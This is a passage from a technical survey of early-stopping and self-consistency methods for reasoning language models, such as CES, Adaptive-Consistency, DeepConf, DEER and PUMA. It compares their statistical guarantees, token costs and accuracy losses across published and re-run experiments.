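An e-process is a running score that works like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and, at each checkpoint, bets a fraction $\lambda_i$ of it, at most half, that the signal will be above its slow-moving average. The amount by which the signal is above or below that average is $\phi_i$, which lies between −1 and 1. After $t$ checkpoints the wealth is

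$$E_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1+\lambda_i\phi_i)$$

If the signal has no tendency to exceed its average, the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to $\alpha$. This limit covers the whole trace, so the software can check after every paragraph and the risk of a false alarm stays at or below $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the model commits to its answer when the wealth reaches 10. If the bet is one half and the signal stays 0.5 above its average, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.25 at each checkpoint and passes 10 at the 11th.

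A second gambler bets that the signal will fall, and the system abstains if this gambler's wealth reaches its limit first. The best signal was the number of successive trial answers that agree, up to eight. Trial-answer confidence worked less well because it tends to level off near its maximum, and a flat signal soon stops exceeding its own average.

The guarantee assumes that the signal has no upward tendency given everything earlier in the trace. It limits false alarms about a rising signal, but not wrong answers. When a model settles on a wrong answer, agreement between trial answers does rise, so the rule commits to that answer, and statistically this does not count as a false alarm.

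Ordinary traces often violate the assumption, because both right and wrong answers tend to settle. For this case, Lee and colleagues give a weaker guarantee that multiplies $\alpha$ by a constant they estimated for each model and set of questions. For the commit rule, the constant ranged from 158 to 1,118. Even at $\alpha=0.01$, the resulting limit on the probability is at least 1.58, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

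The measured losses confirm that $\alpha$ is not an error rate. Across three models and four sets of mathematics questions, early commitment caused premature exits on 25.6% of all traces at $\alpha=0.1$ and 13.5% at $\alpha=0.01$. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the rule more cautious, but the rate of premature exits at a given value depends on the model and questions. At $\alpha=0.1$, it ranged from 16.0% to 40.8%.

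CES can still be an efficient stopping rule. With both kinds of stop allowed, and using half the tokens of full runs, it reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for the best version of Conformal Thinking and 72.6% for full runs. Much of its lead over Conformal Thinking depends on the ability to abstain. When Lee and colleagues allowed only confident stops and gave both methods the same agreement signal, CES reached 56.7% and Conformal Thinking 53.8%. They calibrated Conformal Thinking on only 50 questions, which makes its safety margin very wide, so it would probably have done better with more data.

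These comparisons also use the best setting for each token budget, chosen after the results were known. A developer has to choose $\alpha$ beforehand and can't tell from its value how many right answers the rule will lose. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step for any application that needs a strict limit on wrong answers, which brings back the need for labelled questions.

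## Stopping repeated sampling once the answers agree

Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples several reasoning traces for the same question and returns the most common answer. Each trace starts from the question alone, so the answers come from separate attempts, unlike successive trial answers within one trace. The method relies on mistakes leading to many different answers while different correct approaches lead to the same one.

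In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 68% with one trace per question to 82% with 512. Generating 512 traces for each of the 30 questions took about 277 million tokens. A fixed number of samples wastes compute on easy questions. If a model gives the same answer 99% of the time, the first few of 40 samples almost always settle the vote.

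### Adaptive-Consistency

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed number of samples with a rule called Adaptive-Consistency. After each sample, the software calculates the probability that the leading answer would still be the most common if sampling continued. Sampling stops when this probability exceeds 0.95 or the number of samples reaches a cap, usually 40.

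The standard version compares only the two leading answers. Let $\theta$ be the first answer's share of all the samples that would give one of these two if sampling continued forever. The rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $v_1$ votes for the first answer and $v_2$ for the second, $\theta$ has a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1+1$ and $v_2+1$, and the probability that the first answer is the more common one is

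$$P(\theta>\tfrac12)=\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1}\theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1}\theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}$$

If every sample so far agrees, this simplifies to $1-0.5^{\,v_1+1}$. Three matching samples give 0.9375, which is just short of the threshold, and four give 0.969, so sampling stops at four. Each vote for the other answer delays the stop:

| Votes for the second answer | Votes the leader needs | Total samples | Probability |
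|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 0.954 |

These probabilities are accurate only on average over questions that match the uniform prior, and the risk is higher on a close question. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first four samples all give the more common answer 13.0% of the time and all give the other 2.6% of the time. About one in six stops at four samples therefore returns the less common answer. Later rules control this risk on each question. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one that certifies an absolute majority and another that certifies the most common answer, but neither guarantees that the answer is right.

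Aggarwal and colleagues tested Adaptive-Consistency on 17 sets of reasoning and programming questions with three models, none of which was a reasoning model in the current sense. On the mathematics questions, the average number of samples fell from 40 to 13.8, and accuracy changed from 73.2% to 73.1%. More consistent models needed fewer samples. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 10.0, while the weaker Vicuna-13B averaged 21.7.

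### Early-Stopping Self-Consistency

*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler rule. The software draws samples in small groups, called windows, and stops when every answer in one window is the same. If no window is unanimous, it takes the most common answer among all the samples. Li and colleagues used windows of eight with a cap of 64 samples on MATH, and windows of five with a cap of 40 on the other datasets.

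With GPT-4, the method needed an average of 8.0 samples instead of 40 on GSM8K and 42.4 instead of 64 on MATH, with the same accuracy as the full vote on both. With Llama 2 7B, which got less than 8% of the MATH questions right, it used an average of 62.5 of the 64 samples. The method saves the fewest samples with the least capable models because scattered answers rarely produce a unanimous window.

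Li and colleagues calculate that the answers in a window of eight would all agree on something other than the model's most common answer at most 0.2% of the time. This figure comes from an approximation and is a little too low. An answer that is not the most common has a probability of at most one half, so the exact limit is $0.5^8$, or 0.39%. For a window of five it is 3.1%, and each further window adds another chance of stopping on such an answer. In practice, few questions have two leading answers that are almost equally likely. The early and full votes gave the same answer on at least 99.1% of questions in every comparison Li and colleagues report.

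Requiring unanimity makes the rule slow to stop when the model is mostly but not completely consistent. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, only about a third of five-answer windows are unanimous. Adaptive-Consistency counts all earlier votes, so it can stop when the vote is six to one.

Adaptive-Consistency cost more than Early-Stopping Self-Consistency in Li and colleagues' tests because it sent a new request for every sample, and each request repeated a prompt with several worked examples. On GSM8K with GPT-4, it processed 2,928 prompt tokens and generated 413 tokens per question, at a cost of 15 cents. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency processed 793 and generated 565, at a cost of 8 cents. Adaptive-Consistency would probably cost less with a reasoning model, which writes thousands of tokens in response to a short prompt. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency would still be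 faster, because it samples in windows and the traces in a window can run at the same time.

### Weighting the votes by confidence

Both rules count every vote equally. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to responses in which the model is more confident. If response $i$ has confidence $c_i$, its vote has a weight proportional to $e^{c_i/T}$, where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly confidence affects the weight.

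Suppose three samples give the answer 36 with a confidence of 0.5 each, and two give 40 with a confidence of 0.9 each. At $T=0.2$, a vote for 40 counts $e^{0.4/0.2} \approx 7.4$ times as much as a vote for 36, so 40 wins. At $T=2$, a vote for 40 counts only 1.2 times as much, so 36 wins, as it would in an unweighted vote.

The best confidence signal was P(True). The software prompts the model to rate its response as 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and records the probability of the token 1. This requires processing about 20 extra tokens and generating one. Across nine open-weight models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models, ten samples weighted by confidence were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones on average, or 46% fewer samples.

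The best-calibrated signal was the least useful. When the model stated a rating of 1 or 0, the calibration error after rescaling was 0.005, compared with 0.030 for P(True), but the saving was only 10%. A weighted vote needs a signal that separates right from wrong responses to the same question, and good calibration does not guarantee this. Taubenfeld and colleagues paired right and wrong responses to the same question and found that P(True) was higher for the right response in 62.3% of pairs, while the stated rating was higher in 52.2%. Even P(True) is therefore a weak signal for any single pair, and the vote benefits from combining many responses.

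### Sampling until one response is confident enough

The software would not need a vote if confidence in a single response were reliable. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, train a model to predict how strongly its own samples would agree. For each training question, the model writes several responses and rates each one with P(True). The target confidence for an answer is its share of the summed ratings. If three responses give 12, each rated 0.8, and one gives 15, rated 0.6, the targets are 0.8 for 12 and 0.2 for 15. Training does not require known correct answers. The software then draws one response at a time from the trained model and returns the first whose confidence reaches a threshold.

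On MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B got 83.6% right with an average of 16 samples, compared with 81.0% for a plain vote. But confidence scores from the untrained model, applied to the same responses, gave 83.4%, so calibration contributed little of this gain. Calibration mattered more for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reached 70.8% on an object-counting test with trained confidence and 64.8% without it. Stopping at the first confident response was no better than a confidence-weighted vote at this sample budget, and the two had identical accuracy in eight of nine comparisons.

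Stopping at the first response that exceeds the confidence threshold also gives the model more chances to return a wrong answer. If a model cannot solve a question and 5% of its wrong responses exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 16 samples does is $1-0.95^{16}$, or 56%. A threshold that looks safe for single responses can therefore be unsafe for repeated sampling, so developers should test it with the full number of samples.

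### Deep Think with Confidence

Deep Think with Confidence (DeepConf) combines weighted voting with early stopping of individual traces. It stops and discards a trace when confidence is low, because other traces can supply the answer.

The software measures confidence at each token as the average negative log-probability of the most likely candidates, the same quantity that Nagle and colleagues examined. It averages this over a sliding window of the last 2,048 tokens. A trace's score is its lowest window average, so one low-confidence stretch lowers the score even if confidence is high elsewhere.

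For each new question, the model writes 16 warm-up traces in full, and the software uses their scores to set a cutoff. The strict version sets the cutoff so that only the top 10% of warm-up traces meet it, and the lenient version sets it so that 90% do. Because the cutoff is based on traces for the same question, a hard question with low confidence throughout gets a lower cutoff than an easy one.

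The model then generates more traces. If a trace's window average falls below the cutoff, the software stops the trace immediately and excludes it from the vote.

Finally, each completed trace that meets the cutoff counts as a vote for its answer, weighted by the trace's confidence. Sampling ends when one answer has at least 95% of the total weight or when the number of traces reaches the budget.

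Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf with a budget of 512 traces per question. These are some of the results on four mathematics competitions, with the change in tokens relative to a plain vote over all 512:

| Model and test | Plain vote | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek model (8B), AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7%, 59.0% fewer tokens | 92.5%, 77.9% fewer tokens |
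| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2%, 33.7% fewer | 80.2%, 52.9% fewer |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3%, 37.1% fewer | 92.4%, 55.7% fewer |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0%, 56.0% fewer | 97.9%, 84.7% fewer |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0%, 32.0% fewer | 92.0%, 76.2% fewer |

Each competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 runs, which reduces the noise from sampling traces but not the noise from having so few questions. Their abstract highlights 99.9% accuracy on the 2025 AIME, but that result comes from a different procedure. It saved no tokens because gpt-oss-120b completed all 512 traces before the software kept the 10% with the highest confidence over their final 2,048 tokens.

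Much of the saving in the table comes from ending the sampling when the answers agree, not from cutting off weak traces. Fu and colleagues measured both effects for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME. A plain vote used 200 million tokens. The lenient version of DeepConf used 194 million when it always ran to 512 traces and 88 million when it could stop on agreement. The strict version used 140 million and 66 million, respectively. A plain vote could also stop on agreement, as Adaptive-Consistency does, so comparing DeepConf with a plain vote over a fixed 512 traces makes the contribution of token confidence look larger than it is.

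The gains also depend on the number of traces. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested DeepConf-based voting methods with 128 traces per question and found that they changed the results of a plain vote only slightly, except when they kept just 10% of traces. The study attributes the weaker results of that strict filter to the smaller pool, which leaves about 13 traces to vote, compared with about 51 from a larger pool.

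Strict filtering sometimes reduces accuracy. It lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME by 4.4 points. Fu and colleagues also applied the same filter to completed traces. Keeping the most confident 10% raised accuracy in 12 of 20 model-test combinations and lowered it in 8. They attribute the losses to questions where the most confident traces share a wrong answer.

### When the samples share an error

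Every method that relies on agreement can stop on a wrong answer if the model gives that answer often enough. Li and colleagues show that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time, a vote over 11 samples is right only 8% of the time, and more samples make the wrong answer look more certain. Adaptive-Consistency would stop after four matching wrong answers with the same confidence, 0.969, that it gives to four matching right ones.

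Independent samples can still agree on a wrong answer, because they all come from the same model and share its misconception. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) separates this kind of agreement from any extra dependence among samples in the same run.

Samples can agree strongly and still often be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases, so high agreement did little to predict whether the answer was right.

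This is not an error rate for unanimous answers, since the threshold was 80%. The model, gpt-4.1, is also older and does not write a separate reasoning trace. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version. Ding repeated the comparison with a known version on 48 questions and again found high agreement with 48% accuracy. Part of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content, a weakness specific to multiple-choice tests.

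Stronger models make fewer errors, but voting corrects few of them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. When a frontier model missed a question, it typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. For GPT-5, voting corrected the first answer on only 18 questions and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

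A model's unanimous answers can be mostly correct even when all of its errors are unanimous. Suppose a model is sampled five times on each of 100 questions, its five answers to each question are identical, and it gets 98 questions right. Only 2% of its unanimous answers are wrong. A developer deciding how far to trust a unanimous answer needs this error rate, which depends on how difficult the questions are.

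Reasoning may itself make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode on and off, which changes the behaviour but not the parameters. For each question, he calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, that chance is

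$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

$C$, the chance that two wrong samples match, is 0.6 when four of five wrong samples give the same answer. Reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten combinations of model and test. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also leaves the model with fewer and harder missed questions, which could explain the rise, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The average still rose in all nine combinations that had enough questions.

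The total effect on voting was small because reasoning also made the models err less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Researchers have also tried to detect these errors by measuring how widely the answers spread. Althoubi reports that *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors where all 15 samples agreed with the model's usual answer. A detector based on the spread had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on errors where the samples disagreed. Almost by definition, the AUROC on unanimous errors cannot exceed 0.5, because they have no spread and so can never look less certain than right answers. Detecting them requires a signal other than agreement.

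Weighting votes by confidence might improve on a plain vote, but the evidence is mixed. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Five did before the correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, so weighting could help on only a few questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues found consistent gains, but with non-reasoning models and much larger sets of questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that weighting helped on eight classification tasks, in a small study of gpt-4.1-nano with 16 samples per prompt. These gains may not carry over to reasoning models. When Althoubi turned reasoning on in Qwen3-8B, higher answer probability changed from a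 sign of a right answer to a sign of a wrong one.

Another response is to make the attempts differ more. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between reasoning in words and writing a program that computes the answer, and treats agreement between the two as strong evidence that the answer is correct. An arithmetic mistake in the written reasoning is unlikely to recur in the program, though a misreading of the question could affect both. Using models from different companies may help less than expected. In an exploratory test, Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

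## Testing whether a stopping rule does harm

Stopping rules based on confidence or agreement can end reasoning at a wrong answer. A rule does harm if it stops at a wrong answer when the full run would have reached the right one, or if its checks use more tokens than stopping early saves. The lost answers may not show up in average accuracy, and published token counts sometimes leave out the checks. A developer can measure both kinds of harm in four steps.

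### The test in four steps

The developer first lets the model answer each question without interruption and saves the traces. Software then replays each trace, gives the stopping rule only the text up to each checkpoint, and records where the rule would have stopped. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods this way. Because every method sees the same traces, chance differences between runs can't favour one of them. The replay gives the same stopping decisions as a live run if the method doesn't change the trace before stopping it. DEER meets this condition because it discards failed trial answers and resumes the trace. Methods that suppress words such as "Wait" don't meet it because they change what the model writes along the way.

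Next, the developer counts every token the model generates:

$$C = C_{\text{reasoning}} + C_{\text{final answer}} + C_{\text{checks}} + C_{\text{trial answers}}$$

Suppose a full run takes 5,000 reasoning tokens, and a rule stops it at 3,500 after 14 checks that each generate a trial answer. The checks add 280 tokens if each answer takes 20 tokens, but 8,400 if each answer is a 600-token program. In the second case, the stopped run uses 11,900 tokens in total, more than twice as many as the full run.

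The third step is to compare each early answer with the full run of the same trace:

| | Full run right | Full run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early answer right | Answer kept | Answer rescued |
| Early answer wrong | Premature exit | Wrong either way |

The change in accuracy is the share of rescued answers minus the share of premature exits. A rule that rescues 60 answers in 1,000 and loses 60 has the same accuracy as one that changes nothing, so the developer should report both counts. Some rescues and premature exits happen by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly both at the stop and at the end, and the two answers are independent, a quarter of such questions will look like premature exits and another quarter like rescues.

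Finally, the developer repeats the test on models and tasks that played no part in choosing the rule's settings.

### How often the first stop loses a right answer

Min and colleagues applied the third step to two simple rules. They used stored traces from five models on questions from MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, GPQA and OlympiadBench, and took a trial answer after every reasoning step. The confidence rule stopped when DEER's score first exceeded 0.95, and the agreement rule stopped when three trial answers in a row matched.

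On average, the answer at the first stop was wrong in 44.4% of cases for the confidence rule and 64.1% for the agreement rule. Full runs would have reached the right answer in 42.4% and 54.8% of those cases, respectively. Multiplying the rates gives the share of all stops that were premature exits:

$$0.444\times 0.424\approx 0.19,\qquad 0.641\times 0.548\approx 0.35$$

Out of 100 traces that the confidence rule stops, about 44 end with a wrong answer. If those traces had run to the end, about 19 would have been right and the other 25 would still have been wrong. The agreement rule loses about 35 right answers per 100 stops.

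| Model | Confident stops that were wrong | Share of those that were premature | Premature exits per 100 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, 7B | 48.6% | 41.1% | 20 |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 14B | 46.4% | 39.8% | 18 |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 32B | 36.9% | 28.7% | 11 |
| Nemotron-8B (NVIDIA) | 51.6% | 45.2% | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B | 38.5% | 57.4% | 22 |

Qwen3-30B had the second-lowest rate of wrong stops but the second-highest rate of premature exits. Its full runs were right more often than those of any other model in the test, so a run stopped at a wrong answer was more likely to have reached the right one if it had continued.

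Min and colleagues also varied the confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.97 and the number of matching answers from one to eight, using the 7-billion-parameter model on two of the tests. No setting combined a low error rate with a large saving. They chose a threshold of 0.98 for their own method but didn't test the confidence rule that high, so the experiment doesn't show how a stricter confidence rule would have done.

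### Why DEER loses fewer answers than the replay suggests

The same paper includes live runs of DEER, which uses the same score and threshold. DEER lost far less accuracy than one would expect from 19 premature exits per 100 stops. Its accuracy was 57.9% on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with 58.0% for full runs, and 61.2% on Nemotron-8B, compared with 64.3%. Across all five models, it lost an average of 0.6 percentage points.

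Early stops also correct some answers that full runs get wrong, and Yang and colleagues report that DEER corrected more answers than it broke in their tests. But these corrections can't account for the whole difference. Full runs of Qwen3-30B were right 81.7% of the time, so early stops could correct at most 18.3% of answers. If a rule stopped nearly every trace and lost 22 answers per 100, accuracy would fall by almost 4 points even if the rule corrected every wrong answer. With DEER, accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

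The choice of checkpoints probably explains much of the rest. On MATH-500 with the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 28.8% of the first confident stops in the replay were wrong, compared with 6.6% of DEER's early exits when Yang and colleagues ran it on the same model and questions. The replay checked after every step of roughly 200 to 1,000 characters, including early steps that may only restate the problem. DEER checks only at "Wait", which often comes after the model has reached a result. The two experiments also sampled tokens differently, and DEER's figure probably scores the final answer, which may correct the trial answer.

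As with repeated sampling, each extra check is another chance to accept a wrong answer. When Min and colleagues made their method, PUMA, check after every step, it used 3.3 times as many trial answers, and accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.2% to 56.1%.

The near-tie between 57.9% and 58.0% is also weak evidence that DEER does no harm. Compared with full runs, DEER got three fewer questions right on the 2024 AIME, two more on the 2025 AIME and five more on GPQA. Each AIME set has only 30 questions but counts for a fifth of the overall score, so one AIME question changes that score by 0.67 points. Min and colleagues describe their results as averages over three runs, but every AIME accuracy they report corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 30, as a single run would give. The figures may therefore come from fewer than three runs.

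The agreement rule did as much harm in live use as the replay suggests. Answer Convergence, which stops when successive answers match, reduced Qwen3-30B's overall accuracy from 81.7% to 23.2%. On the two AIME sets, the model got 25 of 30 questions right in full runs and none with the rule.

### DEER's published gains and the re-run

Yang and colleagues report that DEER shortened traces by 19.1% to 80.1% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0 points, in tests with 11 models and 10 benchmarks. In the abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Yang and colleagues give the same ranges. The largest values for both length and accuracy come from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which Min and colleagues also tested:

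| Test | Accuracy, full run → DEER (Yang and colleagues) | Change in tokens | Accuracy, full run → DEER (Min and colleagues) | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.4% → 89.8% | −44.5% | 90.0% → 90.6% | −39.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 41.7% → 49.2% | −28.5% | 50.0% → 40.0% | −14.1% |
| GPQA | 23.7% → 31.3% | −46.6% | 49.0% → 51.5% | +17.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 38.4% → 40.3% | −75.4% | 51.8% → 49.6% | −1.6% |

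The two groups agree fairly well on MATH-500 but not on the other tests. Even the baselines differ widely on GPQA, where full runs scored 23.7% in one paper and 49.0% in the other. The lower score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many runs gave no usable answer.

The token limit is a likely cause. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues limited runs to 16,384 tokens and always took the most probable next token, which can trap a model in a loop. Their full runs on GPQA averaged 10,247 tokens, compared with 7,153 in the re-run. Min and colleagues sampled tokens at random from the model's probabilities, and their limit must have been higher, because one of their models averaged 18,473 tokens on the 2025 AIME.

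A run that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong, so any method that makes the model answer sooner can raise accuracy, even if it stops at a poor moment. On GPQA, the model scored 29.8% with no reasoning, which is also above the full-run score. Yang and colleagues found that DEER's accuracy gains were larger under tighter limits. In one of their examples, the full run found the right answer, got stuck checking it and never gave a final answer. DEER prevents this kind of failure, but a developer could prevent much of it by raising the limit or changing the sampling method, so part of the reported gain comes from a weak baseline.

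The papers probably also differ in which tokens they count. Yang and colleagues measure the length of the model's output, and their pseudocode returns only the final trace, without the discarded trial answers. Min and colleagues count all tokens, including those in trial answers. The difference matters most in programming, where trial answers are long. It could explain most of the gap between savings of 75.4% and 1.6% on LiveCodeBench, although the question sets and token limits may also differ.

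The worst result in the re-run was for Nemotron-8B on GPQA, where DEER used 28,931 tokens per question, more than four times the 7,001 used in full runs. Short trial answers alone are unlikely to have caused this. Yang and colleagues counted about one "Wait" per 260 tokens in a test of another model on MATH-500. At that rate, a 7,000-token trace has about 27 checks, and each would have to add about 800 tokens to account for the extra 22,000, even though each answer is a single letter. The model probably wrote long passages in place of trial answers, or reasoned for much longer than in full runs.

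The threshold may have made this worse. Yang and colleagues note that Nemotron-8B has unusually low confidence, and they lowered the threshold for it. If Min and colleagues kept 0.95, DEER would rarely have stopped the model but would still have used tokens at every check. This is therefore a warning about using a rule with an unsuitable model, rather than a typical result. Even so, DEER used more tokens than full runs on GPQA with all five models.

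A stopping rule can also make answers slower even when it saves tokens. On MATH-500, DEER reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's tokens by 39.6% but raised the average time per question from 0.98 to 1.63 seconds. Overall, it was slower than full runs on all three models that Min and colleagues timed, whereas Yang and colleagues had found it faster. The two groups measured speed with different software. Min and colleagues used vLLM, which is efficient at processing many uninterrupted traces together, so pausing for trial answers may waste more of its capacity.

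### PUMA checks for repetition first

Min and colleagues designed PUMA to take fewer trial answers, and at better moments. A small language model turns each reasoning step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers trained this model on about 700,000 examples to separate steps that make progress from steps that restate or recheck earlier work. PUMA treats a step as repetition if its cosine similarity to the previous step, a measure of how closely the two lists point in the same direction, is above 0.35.

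PUMA takes a trial answer only at a repetitive step. It then waits for the next repetitive step and takes another. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the two answers and $C_1$ and $C_2$ their confidence. The trace ends if

$$C_1>0.98,\qquad A_2=A_1,\qquad C_2\ge C_1-0.03$$

For example, if the model answers 333 with a confidence of 0.99 and later repeats the answer with 0.97, the trace ends. If the second confidence is 0.95, reasoning continues.

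A fallback handles traces that repeat themselves without meeting these conditions. After 50 steps, PUMA can end a trace that has a run of repetitive steps if the best trial answer so far had a confidence above 0.8. The required length of the run depends on the model. Most traces that end this way would have reached a wrong answer even if they had run to the end. Without the fallback, the saving on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 35.6% to 22.6%, so more than a third of the saving came from ending these repetitive traces.

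Across the five models, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens, counting all trial answers, while DEER saved 6.8%. PUMA was also 1.15 to 1.40 times as fast as full runs on the three models that Min and colleagues timed. Its effect on accuracy depends on how the average is calculated. Min and colleagues give each test equal weight for accuracy but each question equal weight for token savings. The two AIME sets contain only 60 of the 1,433 questions but determine 40% of the accuracy score. Weighting every question equally reverses the comparison between the methods:

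| Average over five models | Accuracy change, tests weighted equally | Accuracy change, questions weighted equally | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | −0.6 points | +0.7 points | 6.8% |
| PUMA | +0.8 points | −0.4 points | 26.2% |

All four accuracy changes are small, and chance could account for them. PUMA's gains come mostly from the 2024 AIME and GPQA, and it lost accuracy with four of the five models on OlympiadBench, the largest set. The results support a substantial saving with little change in accuracy, but they don't show that PUMA improves accuracy.

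The comparison on GPQA may also favour PUMA. Min and colleagues found that the ordinary confidence score is too low for a single answer letter, because the letter shares probability with every other token in the vocabulary. For PUMA, they calculated confidence over the four letters alone. DEER's formula has no such correction, which would make a threshold of 0.95 harder to reach.

PUMA also saved tokens on other kinds of task. On LiveCodeBench, with the similarity threshold raised to 0.50, it saved 18% to 19% and lost at most 1.5 points. PUMA checks only about the first 50 tokens of a trial program, so the checks are short but leave out most of the program. On questions with images, it saved 24% to 34% without retuning, and accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points.

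### Ten methods on other models

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten methods, including DEER and PUMA, on five models, most of them newer than those in the original papers. They limited each trace to 32,000 tokens. They introduced two of the methods themselves. EntroCut uses the entropy of the model's predictions, and Statistical Early Exit uses other statistics of the model's uncertainty.

Their measure of efficiency, Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE), compares each method with an oracle that knows the right answers. For each question, the oracle picks the smallest of several fixed reasoning budgets that gives a correct answer. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy without reasoning, $a_H$ the oracle's accuracy and $a_m$ the method's accuracy, and let $C_H$ and $C_m$ be the total tokens used by the oracle and the method. For a method whose accuracy lies between the two reference points, the score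 is approximately

$$\mathrm{TITE}_m=\frac{a_m-a_0}{a_H-a_0}\times\min\left(1,\frac{C_H}{C_m}\right)$$

The first factor is the share of the possible accuracy gain that the method achieves, and the second falls as the method's token use rises above the oracle's. A method that does no better than answering without reasoning scores 0.

On mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, gpt-oss-20b was 38.1% accurate without reasoning and 89.4% accurate with the oracle. DEER reached 77.3%, or 76% of the possible gain. Its TITE was 0.381, so it used roughly twice as many tokens as the oracle. Statistical Early Exit matched the full-run accuracy of 82.4%, but its TITE was only 0.191, which implies about 4.5 times the oracle's tokens. These multiples are approximate because the published scores are averages over several tests.

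DEER's score is twice as high even though it lost 5.1 points of accuracy, so a developer who can't accept that loss shouldn't choose a method by TITE alone. The oracle also benefits from lucky guesses, and no real method could be expected to match it. The change from full-run accuracy is a more direct measure of harm:

| Method | Average accuracy change (points) | Range across five models | Average TITE |
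|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical Early Exit | +0.4 | 0 to +2.0 | 0.22 |
| PUMA | −5.4 | −2.5 to −15.1 | 0.24 |
| EntroCut | −5.8 | −1.6 to −10.2 | 0.32 |
| DEER | −6.0 | −1.7 to −11.6 | 0.31 |
| Answer Convergence | −7.7 | −1.3 to −14.6 | 0.25 |
| Dynasor | −15.5 | −2.7 to −28.3 | 0.22 |
| DTSR (modified) | −18.2 | −0.4 to −28.2 | 0.22 |
| CoDE-Stop | −19.8 | −1.9 to −27.0 | 0.23 |
| Thought Calibration | −25.0 | −9.7 to −49.4 | 0.14 |
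| TERMINATOR | −30.9 | −18.8 to −46.3 | 0.07 |

Most methods did much worse here than in the papers that introduced them. PUMA, which had roughly preserved accuracy in its own tests, lost 2.5 to 15.1 points. The only method with no average loss, Statistical Early Exit, saved few tokens and performed much like full runs.

Differences in setup explain some of the losses. Hosseini and colleagues found that CoDE-Stop needs a separate limit for each model and test set, but Nguyen and colleagues used the default settings for methods that don't require training. They also moved DTSR's question into the trace so that the software could reuse stored computation, although Xiang and colleagues had found a separate prompt more effective. Nguyen and colleagues retrained TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration only on mathematics questions, with their own labels. The results therefore show how these methods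 may perform when someone else sets them up, rather than the best they can do.

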